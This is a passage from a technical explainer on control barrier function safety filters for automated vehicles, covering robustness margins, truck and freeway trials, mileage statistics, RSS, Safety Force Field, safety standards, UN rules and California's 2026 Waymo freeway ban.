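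The margin h therefore never falls below −εδ²/(4γ), and the slightly larger set that ends there is invariant.

With δ = 0.5 m/s² and ε = 3.6, the extra term in the running example is 3.24/3.6 = 0.9 m/s, and the limit drops from −0.56 to −1.06 m/s². The formula guarantees that the headway falls short by at most 23 cm. Here it never falls short, because the worst disturbance lowers h' by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 m/s, exactly what the extra term adds. The formula's bound is looser because it has to hold for every possible L_g h.

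### The truck experiment

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested this method on a full-size truck, a class-8 tractor without a trailer. A computer controlled the engine and brakes while a human steered. The truck was built to receive the lead vehicle's position, speed and acceleration by radio. To make the test runs comparable, the researchers replaced the live data with a recording of a vehicle braking hard from 16 m/s to a stop.

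The required gap depended on both vehicles' speeds. It was about 21.5 m when both travelled at 16 m/s, and 2 m at standstill. The nominal controller was a hand-designed cruise controller. In a simulation with perfect actuators, the ordinary barrier filter kept h nonnegative. On the real truck, h consistently became negative both with and without the filter.

The truck's acceleration had lagged behind the commands and differed from them by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues set δ to 4.5 m/s² and added the extra term. With their low decay rate of 0.1 per second, a constant ε gives very weak guarantees, so they also tried letting it grow with the margin, ε = ε₀e^(kh). This makes the filter more cautious near the edge of the safe set than far inside it. They drove three runs with each of nine settings. The last column of the table shows how far the truck's following distance exceeded the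 cruise controller's 25 m target before the braking began.

| ε₀ | k | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Extra following distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 3 | 0 | −151.9 m | 3.0 m | 6.2 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 m | 0.8 m | 4.3 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
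| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.6 m | −0.9 m | 3.1 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.6 m | −1.0 m | 2.2 m |

Five of the nine settings kept h nonnegative, and the worst violation with the extra term was 1.3 m. Those five all had at least 4.3 m of extra following distance, and the other four had 3.5 m or less. The truck's safety in these runs therefore depended much more on how far back it started than on the guarantee. Letting ε vary improved the guarantee from hundreds of metres to a few metres at about the same following distance. But a guarantee of −3.8 m does not rule out a collision, because the required gap at standstill is only 2 m.

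The runs covered one braking event and one starting speed, and the researchers estimated δ from the same event. A loaded trailer or a wet road could produce larger errors.

Most of the truck's disturbance was a delay, which a filter can partly predict. Molnar and colleagues simulated a similar truck with a 0.5-second delay and an additional lag that the filter's model left out. When the filter treated the whole delay as a disturbance, the truck broke the distance rule slightly and needed large control commands. The truck stayed safe with much smaller commands when the filter predicted across the delay and used the extra term only for the remaining error.

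### Slope, mass and grip

A slope affects the barrier condition by adding a nearly constant acceleration. On a 5% downhill grade, gravity adds 0.49 m/s², which lowers h' by 0.88 m/s in the running example. If the network keeps commanding more acceleration than the filter allows, the car settles 88 cm short of the required headway. If a map or an accelerometer provides the slope, the filter can include it in f(x), leaving only the measurement error as a disturbance.

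If the filter uses the wrong mass, the error in acceleration grows with the size of the command. Suppose the filter calculates brake forces for a 1,500 kg car, but passengers and luggage bring the mass to 1,875 kg. The car then achieves only 80% of each commanded acceleration. The shortfall is 0.11 m/s² for a command of −0.56 m/s² and 0.49 m/s² for a command of −2.45 m/s². A single bound δ has to cover the largest command, which makes it too cautious for gentle braking. A robust filter can instead apply the condition to every mass in a stated range. If the car achieves between 80% and 100% of each command, the limit becomes −0.56/0.8 = −0.7 m/s².

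An *adaptive* filter narrows the range of possible masses while the car drives. Each time the car accelerates or brakes, the filter compares the commanded and measured acceleration and discards masses that do not fit. If the range narrows to between 85% and 100%, the limit rises to −0.65 m/s². The guarantee holds as long as the true mass stays in the range, so the filter must allow for measurement noise when it discards values and must reset the range when someone loads the car. A filter that relies on a single best estimate of the mass can be unsafe while it is still learning.

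Poor grip limits how hard the car can brake, however large the command. If the filter commands −6 m/s² on ice that allows only −1 m/s², a reserve of 10% or 20% on the command makes no difference. The designer has to use the lower braking limit in the barrier and accept the much longer gap it requires. Adaptation is also less help, because gentle driving uses only a small part of the available grip and provides little data about the rest. The permissive filter in Borquez and Fisac's racing simulation had this kind of model error when the track was slippery.

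### Learning the vehicle model

A designer can also reduce model error by training a neural network on driving data. Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, use such a network for *geofencing*, which means keeping a vehicle inside a virtual boundary on a map. They start from a standard physical model of a car with tyre forces and add two learned corrections:

x' = [f(x) + Δf(x)] + [g(x) + Δg(x)]u

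The corrections Δf and Δg account for effects such as load shifting between the wheels. Both depend on the state but not on the command u, so u still enters the model linearly. A general neural model could be nonlinear in u, and a linear constraint might then approximate it badly. Setting both corrections to zero recovers the physical model.

The barrier h is the distance to the boundary. At each step, the filter simulates the car for 0.3 seconds under a constant command and requires the final distance to be at least 60% of the present distance or a fixed target, whichever is larger. It estimates how small changes in steering rate and drive force would alter the final distance, and a quadratic program uses these estimates to find the nearest command that meets the requirement. As in a backup CBF, simulating ahead also handles the relative degree.

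Small test changes are misleading near the actuator limits. For example, if the brakes are already fully on, testing more braking has no effect. The filter therefore limits its test steering rates to what the actuator can do and estimates the effect of braking from a step towards full braking.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the method did significantly better than both the purely physical model and neural models without this structure, for electric and combustion cars alike. It has no strict guarantee, because the optimization problem has a slack variable on the safety constraint and nobody has proved a bound on the learned model's error. The look-ahead is also short, at 0.3 seconds. A car at 20 m/s covers 6 m in that time but needs 33 m to stop when braking at 6 m/s². Distance alone is therefore not enough at that speed, so Yu and Scheidegger add a version of the barrier that takes speed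 into account.

To restore a guarantee, a designer would need a bound on the remaining error to use as δ. Measuring this error on test drives has the same problem as calibrating a perception network, because the test roads may not include the ice or the load that causes the largest error.

### When the reserves add up

The corrections interact. An unknown acceleration also acts during the delay, so both the predicted state and the response to the new command are uncertain. Over the same delay, an error in the measured speed adds to the error in the predicted gap. The next table adds these effects one at a time in the running example, assuming the worst case for each.

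| Effect added | Highest permitted acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| None | −0.56 m/s² |
| Delay of 0.3 s | −1.39 m/s² |
| Time steps of 0.1 s | −1.44 m/s² |
| Unknown acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s² | −2.19 m/s² |
| Errors of 2 m in the gap and 0.5 m/s in the front car's speed | −3.66 m/s² |

In steady traffic at 20 m/s, these reserves only lengthen the following distance from 36 m to about 40 m. But if the front car has just cut in, a filter limited to comfortable braking of 2.45 m/s² has no command that satisfies the barrier condition once sensing errors are included, though emergency braking would still satisfy it.

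Kiss and colleagues give an exact test for this conflict in filters that control how fast the command changes. They treat the distance rule and the acceleration limit as two barriers, each with its own reserve. A command can always satisfy either barrier alone. During braking, however, the distance rule may require the command to fall while the acceleration limit requires it to rise. A solution then exists only if the two requirements, including the reserves, overlap. Adding a reserve can make compatible barriers incompatible, so the designer has to repeat the test after adding each one. Including the braking distance in the barrier reduces the number of states where the two can conflict.

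Building the errors into the safe set is safer, because the filter then acts before the reserves exceed what the brakes can deliver. In the earlier example, the car approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, with 40 m left before the required clearance. With ideal brakes at 6 m/s², it could stop with 6.7 m to spare. If the brakes respond after 0.3 seconds and reliably deliver only 5.5 m/s², it needs 42.4 m, of which 6 m is for the delay and 36.4 m for braking. The car is then already 2.4 m outside the certified set when it detects the stopped vehicle, and the filter can only brake fully, without a guarantee that the car will stop in time.

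## Testing a filtered vehicle and judging the safety claim

The claim "this car is safe because it has a barrier-function filter" relies on a theorem and on the car meeting the theorem's assumptions. A reviewer can check the theorem on paper, but only tests can show whether the car meets those assumptions. Collision counts are a poor test of this. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the vehicle never crashed with the standard backup filter, but it left the filter's certified set in 14 of 60 runs.

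### Evidence to ask for

| Evidence | Fault it reveals |
| --- | --- |
| Proof that h is a valid CBF under the real braking, steering and tyre limits | a barrier that demands more than the car can deliver |
| Every step at which the optimisation had no solution, with the state at that step | conflicting constraints, or a car outside its certified set |
| Size and duration of any slack on a safety constraint | lapses that a solver hides by always returning a command |
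| Time outside the certified set, and the lowest value of h | errors in sensing, timing or the vehicle model |
| Rates of fallback and intervention, and the size of corrections | a network that leans on the filter, or a filter that is too cautious |
| Computing time at the 99.9th percentile and at its maximum | commands that arrive late |
| Jerk, standstills and travel time | chattering, and places where the filter traps the car |

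The proof should specify the hardest braking, top speed, road surfaces and behaviour of other drivers that it assumes. A proof that assumes unlimited control commands is not enough. If the barrier is a neural network, the reviewer also needs to know which region of states the verification program covered.

If the QP has slack on its safety constraint, a record without infeasible steps means nothing until the reviewer has seen the slack.

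The filter's own value of h does not show measurement errors, as in the Segway test by Cosner and colleagues. A test car therefore needs a second, more accurate source for the gap and speeds, such as satellite positioning on both vehicles, so that the reviewer can recompute h from the reference data.

A low intervention rate may mean that the network drives well, or that the test never brought the car near the edge of the safe set and so did not exercise the filter. The team should also run the filter with a deliberately bad controller and introduce faults, such as deleting a vehicle from the perception output, delaying the brakes by 0.3 seconds, or loading the boot. If the added brake delay does not show up in the log, engineers cannot use the log to detect a real one.

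The average computing time does not show how often a step runs slow. If one calculation in 1,000 overruns, a filter that makes ten decisions per second is late every 100 seconds, and one that makes 200 per second is late every five seconds. The car's response to a late answer matters as much as how often answers are late.

### Full-size vehicles in traffic

Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, tested a zeroing barrier filter on a Toyota RAV4 in Nashville, mostly on freeways, with a trained driver ready to take over. The nominal controller held a set speed and ignored the car in front, so without the filter it would have run into slower traffic. The filter enforced a two-second gap with the barrier function h = D − 2v and a decay rate of 0.1 per second.

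Gunter and colleagues recorded 1.9 hours of active control and 106 episodes of car following. In 55 of them, the car started outside the safe set, for example because another driver had cut in, and it returned to a safe gap every time. But the car did not always stay in the safe set. Its time gap fell as low as 1.17 seconds, and its largest shortfall in distance was 8.7 m. They suspect that sensor and actuator errors, delays and the slope of the road caused these violations.

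The low decay rate probably made the shortfall worse. If the car's acceleration always exceeds the filter's command by e, h settles where 0.1h = −2e, which is 20 m below zero for every 1 m/s² of error. An error of 0.44 m/s², about what a 4.4% downhill slope causes, would eventually produce the whole 8.7 m shortfall. With a decay rate of 1, the same error would produce a shortfall of 0.9 m. The figures also come from the car's own radar, so they would not reveal a constant error in the radar.

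A second trial went better. In *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?*, Gunter, Nice and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 hours of car-following data in congested freeway traffic. When the car started in the safe set, its gap fell short of the safe distance by at most 3.4 m, and 90% of the violations were under 2 m. After a merge that left the gap more than 5 m short, the car was recovering more than 98% of the time. The smallest gap was 11.7 m, so the car never came close to a collision. After comparing the commands with the car's actual motion, they suspect that it braked less than the filter commanded.

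A reviewer could accurately describe either trial as "no collisions" or as "the guarantee failed", but the second description is more useful because it leads to a repair. Alan and colleagues judged their truck runs the same way, by computing h from the recorded data.

### A driver who tries to leave the lane

In two other trials, a human driver served as the controller that the filter was meant to correct. Both trials used the same experimental electric car, whose computer can override the steering and motors, on a closed skidpad (a large paved test area).

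In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) used an elliptical safe set over heading and sideways position, built like the one by Jiang and colleagues. The car drove at a constant 6, 8 or 10 m/s (22 to 36 km/h). At the start of each run, the computer placed a virtual lane 3.5 m wide around the car. The driver, who could not see the lane, tried to steer out of it and noticed the edges only when the filter intervened. The filter ran 200 times per second with a decay rate of 1.

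The car stayed in the lane at all three speeds, with sideways acceleration below 2 m/s², but its state left the ellipse slightly in places. The model leaves out a delay in the car's response to steering, which probably comes from flex in the steering system and tyres. The car still stayed in the lane because the ellipse is smaller than the full set of positions and headings that fit between the lines. A log of lane departures would not have shown this fault, and at motorway speed the same delay could take the car out of the lane. Vörös and colleagues say that higher speeds need a model with tyre dynamics and steering compliance.

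Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, tested a much harder case, in which the driver drifts, keeping the car in a controlled slide. The safe set is an ellipse that approximates the states from which steering can still stop a spin. Its two axes are rotation speed and *sideslip*, the angle between where the car points and where it is going. In the 7 m/s example, they found these states by simulating the car at full opposite lock. The driver and the filter share control of steering and drive torque. The car used its four motors and rear steering to imitate a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow.

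On the track, the filter kept the car within its safe domain, including during a figure-of-eight drift. In simulation, when a driver started a drift with too much power, the filter removed up to 678 of the 856 Nm of torque requested and turned the steering wheel 11.4 radians away from the driver's position. By the paper's steering ratio, that puts the front wheels at about 93% of full lock. The QP contains no actuator limits, which Dallas and colleagues found unnecessary because the car's actuators are fast. However, fast actuators still can't steer past full lock, so a reviewer would want to see what happens when the filter reaches that limit. The QP also has a slack variable. The published computing time of 38.7 microseconds is an average from simulation.

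### Few of these trials involve a learned controller

None of the four trials above used a neural driving controller. The snow tests by Xiao and colleagues used one with a barrier layer on a full-size Lexus. *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller* (Gunter, Bunting and colleagues, 2025) also tested one, with a barrier function supervising it. Most of the other evidence for learned controllers comes from simulators and small robots.

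The proof of the invariance theorem covers any nominal command, whether it comes from a human, a cruise controller or a network, and a driver who tries to leave the lane is a demanding test. But intervention rates, comfort and progress depend on the controller, so a trial with a human or a cruise controller can't predict them for a network. A human driver also sees the road independently of the filter, whereas a network may use the same cameras as the filter.

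### How much collision-free driving proves

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The chance of driving n kilometres without one is e^(−rn). A rate is compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, as long as this chance is at least 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

r = 3.0/n

Xu and colleagues simulated 115 km of roundabout driving without a crash, which therefore shows only that the crash rate is below about one per 38 km. By the same rule, the 1.17 hours of car following in Nashville show only that the rate is below one crash per 23 minutes.

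Human drivers do far better than either bound. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, US police reported about 6.1 million crashes in 2023 over some 5.2 trillion vehicle-kilometres. That is one per 850,000 km. A given car crashes somewhat more often than that, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle and many minor ones are never reported to the police. There was one death per 128 million km, and the death rate has fallen since.

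| Claim to show at 95% confidence | Distance needed without such an event |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than one crash per 38 km | 115 km |
| Fewer police-reported crashes than the human average | 2.5 million km |
| Fewer deaths than the human average | 380 million km |

If one crash occurs during testing, the distance needed rises from 2.5 million km to about 4 million. For scale, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that all companies with testing permits together drove more than 9 million test miles (14.5 million km) on the state's roads in a year. At that pace, they would need 26 years to cover the distance in the last row.

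Test kilometres are not independent of one another. A thousand laps of one roundabout in dry weather repeat much the same test and provide little evidence about driving in rain. Simulation makes it easy to cover long distances, but if the simulated brake delay is wrong, even a billion kilometres of results describe the simulated vehicle rather than the real one.

The best argument for a filter with a proof is that the proof still holds after a team retrains the network. The old mileage no longer describes the car exactly, so the team has to collect much of the statistical evidence again. The proof's assumptions also need evidence, but some are much easier to test than a crash rate. For example, a team can measure a brake delay in an afternoon.

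### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a barrier

The car industry has rules that resemble barrier functions. The best known is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It sets a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vτ + ½pτ² + (v + pτ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L)

If the result is negative, d is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v and v_L, τ is the rear car's response time, p is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the braking it is sure to deliver, and b_L is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is the distance it then needs to stop, and the last is the distance in which the front car can stop.

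In barrier form, the rule is h = D − d. Whether this is a valid CBF depends on the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_L:

1. Differentiating h gives h' = v_L − v − (τ + (v + pτ)/b)u + (v_L/b_L)u_L, where u_L is the front car's acceleration.
2. With u_L = −b_L, the last term is −v_L and cancels the first.
3. If the rear car brakes at u = −b, what remains is h' = τ(b + p).

This is positive, so full braking raises the margin even while the front car makes an emergency stop. (Where the formula for d is negative, h is the gap. If b is no larger than b_L, the front car is at least as fast in this case, so the gap cannot shrink.) With a response time of half a second, p = 2 and b = 6 m/s², the margin grows by 4 m every second. RSS therefore gives a valid barrier with slack, provided the car actually brakes at b.

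In the running example, with b_L = 8 m/s², the required distance is 32.9 m and the car has a margin of 7.1 m. If the car can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, it needs 51.3 m. The formula does not determine these braking values. IEEE standard 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that such models must make, but leaves most of the numbers to the designer.

RSS leaves the controller free while h is positive. Once the distance becomes unsafe, it requires the car to brake at b or harder after the response time, much as a shield would. A barrier filter restricts the controller even inside the safe set. With γ = 1 and a margin of 7.1 m, it limits the car's acceleration to +0.52 m/s² if the front car is holding its speed. To compute this limit, the filter needs the front car's acceleration, which is hard to measure. If it instead always assumes that the front car is making an emergency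 stop, it needs another 20 m of margin to hold 20 m/s.

Besides distance, RSS has rules for cutting in, right of way and blocked views, and it assigns responsibility when cars get too close. In the roundabout simulation by Xu and colleagues, one car pulled out too close in front of another, and it would have been at fault under a right-of-way rule.

### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field*, published in 2019, gives every road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop in the lane, and calculates the space each would occupy at each moment while carrying it out. NVIDIA calls this the road user's *claimed set*. Two road users are in an unsafe state when their claimed sets overlap, meaning that they would be in the same place at the same time even if both braked. A *safety potential* measures the overlap. While two claimed sets overlap, both road users must reduce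 the potential at least as fast as their safety procedures would.

This is close to a backup barrier function in which everyone brakes. The potential acts as a negative margin, and the safety procedure always satisfies the constraint, just as the backup command does. The basic rule constrains a car only once the claimed sets meet, so it has no equivalent of a decay rate that makes the car slow down earlier. Its collision guarantee also assumes that other road users respond with their own safety procedures, which a driver looking at a phone does not do.

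### What companies disclose

Mobileye says that RSS is part of the driving policy in its automated systems, and NVIDIA describes the Safety Force Field as part of its driving software. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA describes two programs running side by side, an end-to-end network that drives the car and a conventional program that provides guardrails. A filtered car divides the work in the same way, but this similarity does not mean that the guardrails are barrier functions.

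Public descriptions like these don't include the braking limits a check assumes, how often the check intervenes or what happens when no command passes it. An outsider therefore can't use them to fill in the table of evidence above, but a regulator can ask for the data.

### Where a filter fits into the standards

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A team may split an ASIL D requirement between two elements, so that the filter meets ASIL D and the network needs only ordinary quality management. This option is a large part of a filter's commercial appeal, because nobody knows how to develop a large network to ASIL D in the usual way. The split is allowed only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. A filter that takes obstacle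 positions from the driving network is not sufficiently independent, and a filter that shares a processor with the network needs protection from the network's faults.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, for example when low sun dazzles a camera or a designer overlooked a situation. Most violations of a barrier proof's assumptions fall into this category, such as the front car braking harder than b_L or the road offering less grip than modeled. Under the standard, the team looks for conditions that trigger such failures and works to reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. A barrier proof can't reduce that number because it covers only the hazards in h.

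UL 4600 covers the *safety case*, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. It also calls for indicators that show when a claim has become false. If the argument includes the claim that no car in front brakes harder than 8 m/s², the fleet should count the cars that do. A recorded deceleration of 9 m/s² disproves the claim even if nobody was hurt.

California now also requires a safety case, under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April and describes in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one before they apply for commercial deployment. By the formula above, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the crash rate is below one per 27,000 km, a bound about 30 times the human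 rate of police-reported crashes. This mileage is too little to establish safety by itself, so the safety case has to supply the rest of the argument. Companies must also report hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles, which may reveal a filter that brakes late or leaves the vehicle stuck.

### The UN rules

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane on motorway-like roads. Since 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h. One of its requirements is practically a barrier function. If a slower vehicle cuts in and holds its speed, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

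w/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds

where w is the closing speed in m/s. The car must also have had a chance to see the other vehicle moving over. Multiplying by w turns the rule into a distance:

h = D − 0.35w − w²/12

This is a stopping-distance barrier with braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.35 seconds. It requires 3.8 m at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 24 m at 15 m/s. The regulation uses it to decide which cut-ins the car must handle without a collision, and does not use it to limit how closely the car may follow. A reviewer can use it to test whether the filtered car avoids a collision from every state with h ≥ 0, as it should.

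A broader UN regulation is meant to cover automated driving systems in general, and the UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track tests, road tests and in-service monitoring. It does not prescribe a control method, so a manufacturer could use a barrier proof as evidence but would still have to justify the proof's assumptions.

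### A closed lane with nothing in it

In November 2026 California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating on the state's freeways without a human driver. The case is relevant here because of the hazard, though nothing in the accounts of the case suggests that Waymo uses barrier functions.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were running a *traffic break*, in which police drive ahead of traffic to slow all lanes. The order took effect on November 11. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the department had found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones with workers and equipment present.

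The problem had occurred before. *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) describes a recall that Waymo filed in June for 3,871 driving systems. On May 18, seven of its cars had driven between the cones that marked closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. In April, cars in Phoenix had passed signs for closed ramps in six incidents. According to the filing, the software in the May incidents either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in late July, a little over three months before the US 101 incident.

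A distance barrier would not have stopped these cars. The closed lane may be empty for hundreds of metres, so the gap ahead is large and h is well above zero. Cones stand several metres apart, and a car can pass between two without touching either, so a separate barrier for each cone also stays positive. In the traffic break, the patrol cars are moving and have free road beside them, and the distance rule does not forbid passing them.

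A designer could treat the row of cones as one continuous wall and define h as the distance to it, minus the stopping distance. But the perception system must recognise that the cones mark a closure, and at 29 m/s (65 mph), with braking of 6 m/s², it must do so at least 70 m ahead. The designer also needs a backup manoeuvre. Stopping in a live freeway lane is dangerous, and changing lanes requires a gap in the traffic. If the car cannot both avoid another vehicle and stay out of the closure, somebody has to decide which constraint to relax.

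The April rules help with some closures. Local emergency officials can send manufacturers a digital boundary around an emergency, which gives a filter exact coordinates. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of the area. A car at 29 m/s covers about 3.5 km in that time, so it still has to recognise a closure by itself. It also has to recognise roadworks that are not emergencies, because these boundaries don't cover them.

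Crash statistics did not reveal this hazard either. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that the US 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. For a car with a barrier filter, that evidence would have to come from tests of perception and of the traffic rules built into the software, because the invariance proof covers the closure only after someone has written it into h.
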